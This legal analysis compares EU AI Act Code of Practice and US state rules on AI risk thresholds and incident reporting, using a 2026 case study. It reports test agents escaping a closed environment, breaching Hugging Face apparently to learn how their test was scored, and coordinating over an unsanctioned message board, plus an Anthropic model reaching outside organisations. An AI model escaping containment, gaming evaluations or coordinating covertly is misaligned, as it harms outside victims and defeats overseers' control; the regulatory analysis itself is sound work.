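Lawyers call a precise requirement a rule and an open one a standard. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by timing. Legislators decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide much of what a standard requires afterwards.

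Rules therefore take more work to write than standards but less to follow and enforce, because drivers don't have to predict what a court will consider excessive. Kaplow argues that writing a rule is worth the effort when similar situations arise often. If situations are rare and vary widely, legislators would waste effort on cases that never happen, and deciding each case as it arises may take less work.

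The state laws combine rules with standards. The threshold of "more than $1 billion" is a rule about which disasters count, while "material" is a standard. The limit on a model's capability is also a rule, but each company writes its own and must then publish it and keep to it.

Few companies develop frontier models, and their models change quickly, so Kaplow's argument gives some support to standards. That support is weaker than it appears, because courts make a standard clearer by deciding cases, and there may never be many cases about billion-dollar cyber-attacks. Companies also face the same questions at every release, such as how large a safety margin to leave after a hacking test. Answering those questions in advance could be useful, even if the answers needed revision every year.

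In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply this debate to advanced AI. They recommend that policymakers start with high-level principles, because the risks are poorly understood and safety practices are immature, and move towards specific rules as they learn more. The Code roughly follows this path. But they also want regulators to supervise developers closely and urgently build up their own expertise, because companies can do as they like if nobody enforces the principles. The AI Office may find this hard with about 40 people in its safety unit.

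Supporters of numerical thresholds can reasonably say that legislators, who answer to voters, should decide how large a disaster must be to count. Under the state laws, no developer can say that an attack that kills 60 people is too small for its framework, whereas a signatory to the Code might try to argue that such an attack was not "large-scale". A high figure also keeps regulators from spending time on ordinary fraud. And because the three states chose the same figure, a company can prepare one analysis for all of them.

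The case for qualitative wording is particularly strong for cyber-attacks because much of the damage comes from incidents that each cost far less than $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues expected such common attacks to cause most of the added harm from public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview. In the hospital example, thirty ransomware attacks at EUR 50 million each would cost EUR 1.5 billion, though none would come close to the $1 billion figure on its own. An official applying the Code can consider all thirty together, and can also take account of stolen state secrets that have no market price.

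A fixed figure also gives a developer whose estimate is $1.1 billion a reason to look for assumptions that bring it down to $900 million. With evidence this uncertain, the developer will often find some. Under the Code, a reduction of that size would make little difference to whether an attack counted as large-scale.

Much of the problem with repeated attacks comes from requiring a single incident, and legislators could change that requirement while keeping a numerical threshold. SB 1047 already counted a "series of cyberattacks" together, and a threshold for total losses over a year would cover the thirty hospitals. Such a threshold would not address espionage, and companies would still have to work out how capable a model must be to cause losses on that scale.

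## Reporting a cyber incident under each set of rules

A developer that learns its model was involved in an attack may have to report this to the authorities. The EU's Code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm and gives no figures for its size. The state laws list four kinds of reportable incident, two of which depend on the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

### The EU deadlines

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Measure 9.3 of the Code turns this phrase into four deadlines.

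| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyber-attacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

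The deadlines run from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the attack. A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed to the harm, even indirectly, is enough. Measure 9.1 requires the signatory to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, news, social media and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report them. The deadlines don't apply in "exceptional circumstances", which the Code doesn't define.

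One attack can meet several of these conditions. In the earlier case of ransomware in hospitals, the signatory would have ten days to report if only the two deaths counted, but it has five because the attack is also a serious breach. The two-day deadline applies only if the disruption is irreversible as well as serious. A closure that ends after a week may not meet that condition, but the permanent loss of a hospital's patient records might.

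The Code doesn't define how bad a breach must be to count as "serious". A signatory could look to the €500,000 loss threshold in the EU's cybersecurity rules for digital businesses, which serves a similar purpose in deciding whether a single event is bad enough to report. But that threshold isn't binding under the Code, and a signatory may not know the victim's losses within five days.

The signatory's first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence that the model was involved, the signatory's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. It also notes anything the signatory doesn't yet know. The signatory then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, which means taking steps to repair the harm where possible and to address the related systemic risks. The final report is due within 60 days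 after the incident is resolved, and adds a root cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed, and any related patterns found through monitoring.

Signatories can cover several similar incidents in one set of reports if they keep to the deadlines for the first incident. A company whose model helped with thirty ransomware attacks in the same week could report them together.

### What counts as a serious incident

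The Act has its own definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes. It is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights;
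- serious harm to property or the environment.

This list does not include cybersecurity breaches, so the Code's five-day trigger has no counterpart in the Act. The Code's other three triggers follow the list closely. This difference matters because the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definition of any term defined in Article 3, including "serious incident".

On a narrow reading, Measure 9.3 sets deadlines only for events that are already serious incidents under the Act. A breach would then need to cause one of the four harms before anyone had to report it. The five-day trigger would still shorten the deadline for some breaches. If attackers stole medical records and this infringed EU data-protection law, for example, the signatory would have to report the theft within five days instead of fifteen.

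On a wide reading, signatories have agreed to report every serious breach, whether or not harm follows. Measure 9.3 sets no further condition for reporting a breach, and it expressly includes the theft of model weights, which may not cause any of the four harms for months, if ever. The Code's recital on interpretation also favours the reading that best serves the assessment of systemic risk. A thief with the weights can remove the model's safeguards, so the AI Office would want to know about the theft before anyone uses the model in an attack.

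The wide reading probably better describes what signatories agreed to. But the Commission can fine a provider only for infringing the Act, not simply for breaking a promise in the Code. If a signatory didn't report a cybersecurity breach that caused none of the four harms, its lawyers would rely on Article 3(49). A developer that hasn't signed the Code would have an even stronger case, since it never agreed to the five-day trigger.

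The term "AI system" creates a second gap. Under the Act, a model becomes part of a system when someone combines it with other components, such as a user interface. A hacking agent clearly fits this description because it combines a model with tools and the software that runs it, but a stolen file of weights may not fit if nobody has run it yet.

Recital 115 of the EU AI Act supports a wider reading on this point. Under it, a provider should report when the "development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. This wording helps with the difference between models and systems, but it does not add cybersecurity breaches to the list of harms.

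Official guidance has not closed either gap. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on reporting under Article 73, which applies to high-risk AI systems such as some medical or recruitment tools. The draft mentions the separate duty on providers of models with systemic risk but expressly does not cover it. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many terms in the definition vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion.

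The Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models on 4 November 2025. Providers can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c), and its fields match the information the Code requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reported that the Commission wanted reports to be consistent and transparent.

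The law firm act legal found in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the reporting form has no field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final, although the deadlines depend on which it is. More seriously, the form helps a company only after it has decided to report. A company in doubt should probably file, since neither the Commission nor the Code treats a report as an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this with data-breach notices under EU privacy law, which don't automatically lead to penalties, but adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

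### Critical safety incidents in the state laws

California, New York and Illinois call a reportable event a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, that all three laws define the term identically. The definition covers four kinds of incident.

| Critical safety incident | Does it require actual harm? | Does it depend on the figures of 50 people or $1 billion? |
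|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of model weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | Yes, but one injured person is enough | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Yes, above the figures | Yes |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | Yes, but one injured person is enough | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No | Yes, because "catastrophic risk" is defined by them |

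California's SB 53 gives the developer 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York requires a report within 72 hours.

These laws are stricter about injuries than their definition of catastrophic risk suggests, because two of the four kinds of reportable incident require only one injured person. But they cover very little ordinary misuse. If the gang in the hospital case had subscribed to the model like any other customer and directed the attack themselves, nobody would have stolen the weights, and the developer wouldn't have lost control of the model in any obvious sense. The attack is also below the catastrophic-risk figures, so the developer would probably have nothing to report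 under the state laws. A signatory to the Code would have five days to report it.

Financial harm alone is reportable only above $1 billion, and the theft of a model's weights only once someone has been hurt. Arnold and Llerena argue that model theft and loss of control should be reportable even without harm. They also see a circular problem in the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The developer may need a full investigation to establish this, but reporting is meant to produce that information. The Code partly avoids this problem by accepting reports based on reasonable suspicion and letting the company add details later.

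The state laws go further than the Code in one case, when a model deceives its developer but causes no harm. The Code treats this at most as a "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss alone doesn't require a signatory to file a report, but the signatory may have to reassess its Framework if the near miss suggests that the risk from one of its models is unacceptable.

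### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data sets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from an internal test of its models' hacking ability. According to Arnold and Llerena, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, apparently without any human telling them to.

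In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the aim was to steal the answers to the test. METR, which investigated the breach, concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Nobody was physically hurt, and the financial harm appears to have been limited.

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in July. Arnold and Llerena argue that even California arguably didn't require a report. The first three kinds of incident drop out because there was no injury and no loss near $1 billion. That leaves deception, which has three elements:

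- **Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. In July the public record didn't show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.** This is arguably met. OpenAI was testing hacking ability in a closed environment and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company.
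- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to show, because a breach with limited losses is a long way from mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

METR's later findings help with the first element but don't settle it. The supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, which shows that they got round OpenAI's controls but is weaker evidence that they deceived anyone.

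The third element may be closer to being met than Arnold and Llerena suggest. For cyber-attacks, the definition of catastrophic risk requires a model to act without meaningful human oversight, and this attack met that condition against a real company, though it lacked scale. A prosecutor could argue that the same agents might have done far more damage to a different target, but would have to show that the breach made a disaster materially more likely, not just that the models were good at hacking. On balance, their doubt about the duty to report seems justified.

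By contrast, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this breach was reportable under the EU's AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists Herbosch among the 60 independent experts on the panel that advises the AI Office.

The case for a report under Measure 9.3 as written is simple. OpenAI has signed the Code, its models carried out a cyber-attack, and a break-in at a platform that many other developers rely on is hard to describe as minor. If OpenAI first learned of its models' involvement from Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, the five-day reporting deadline fell on 21 July, the day OpenAI went public about the incident.

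Under the narrow reading, whether an incident must be reported depends on what the agents damaged or saw. The intrusion at Hugging Face may count as harm to property, but it is unclear whether that harm was serious. If the agents reached personal data about people in the EU, the breach may also have infringed data-protection law. An equally or more skilful intrusion that exposed no personal data and left everything working might meet none of the Act's four conditions and so go unreported.

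Bastians and Herbosch note that OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission "bilaterally" before the incidents became public. In Anthropic's similar incident, one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The official's statement does not make clear whether either company filed a formal serious-incident report. A company may also disclose an incident out of caution, so OpenAI's disclosure is weak evidence that it had a duty to disclose.

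### Whether the Act covers models in testing

Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to them. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports the argument that the AI Office has no authority over testing because of the Act's research exemption. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion.

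The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory. This exception fits the breach poorly because OpenAI had tried to keep its agents in a closed environment, even though the breach reached another company's network.

Better arguments for the other side come from Recital 115, which refers to incidents caused by a model's "development" as well as its use, and from duties that begin before release, such as the duty to notify the European Commission of a model in development. The Code goes further and applies incident reporting to a model's whole life, including development before it reaches the market. But a voluntary code can't remove an exemption from the Act, so its provisions are more useful for showing that a signatory broke its commitments than for justifying a fine.

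The answer may differ for the two OpenAI models, because Arnold and Llerena describe only one of them as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in July, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on an exemption for work done before release. It could still argue that the test concerned a separate version without the usual filters. The Code's glossary counts against this argument, because it generally treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model when a signatory assesses systemic risk.

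If a model really is unreleased, the exemption would leave the AI Office without a mandatory report when it may know least. Arnold and Llerena expect companies' internal models to be more capable than their public ones and often to have fewer safeguards. California's law is clearer because its definition of a frontier model doesn't depend on release. A developer there can still argue that the harm was too small to report, but not that the model was only in testing, unless the test was designed to make the model deceive its developer.

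### The Commission's inquiries

Experts saw in the breach two risks that had long worried policymakers, loss of control and the use of models for cyber-attacks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. The Code lists both as specified systemic risks, so a signatory's risk assessment must cover such an escape whichever of the two it is classed as. On 9 October the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

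Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. These were general requests, which began in August. One question, Constantin reports, was whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks on outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

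By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission had asked for more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected any EU-based organisation. Its spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

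The people who spoke to Bloomberg acknowledged the research exemption, but thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then examine how the companies had judged and contained the risk without first proving that they had reported too late. The dispute about testing would remain, because the duty to assess risk comes from the same Act and the same exemption could apply to it.

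A fine for a late first report in July would also be easy to challenge because the Commission's enforcement powers began only after the attack on Hugging Face and after OpenAI's public disclosure. A fine for a later failure would be harder to challenge. If OpenAI sent a first report on 21 July and hadn't resolved the incident, its next update was due by 18 August, when the Commission already had its powers.
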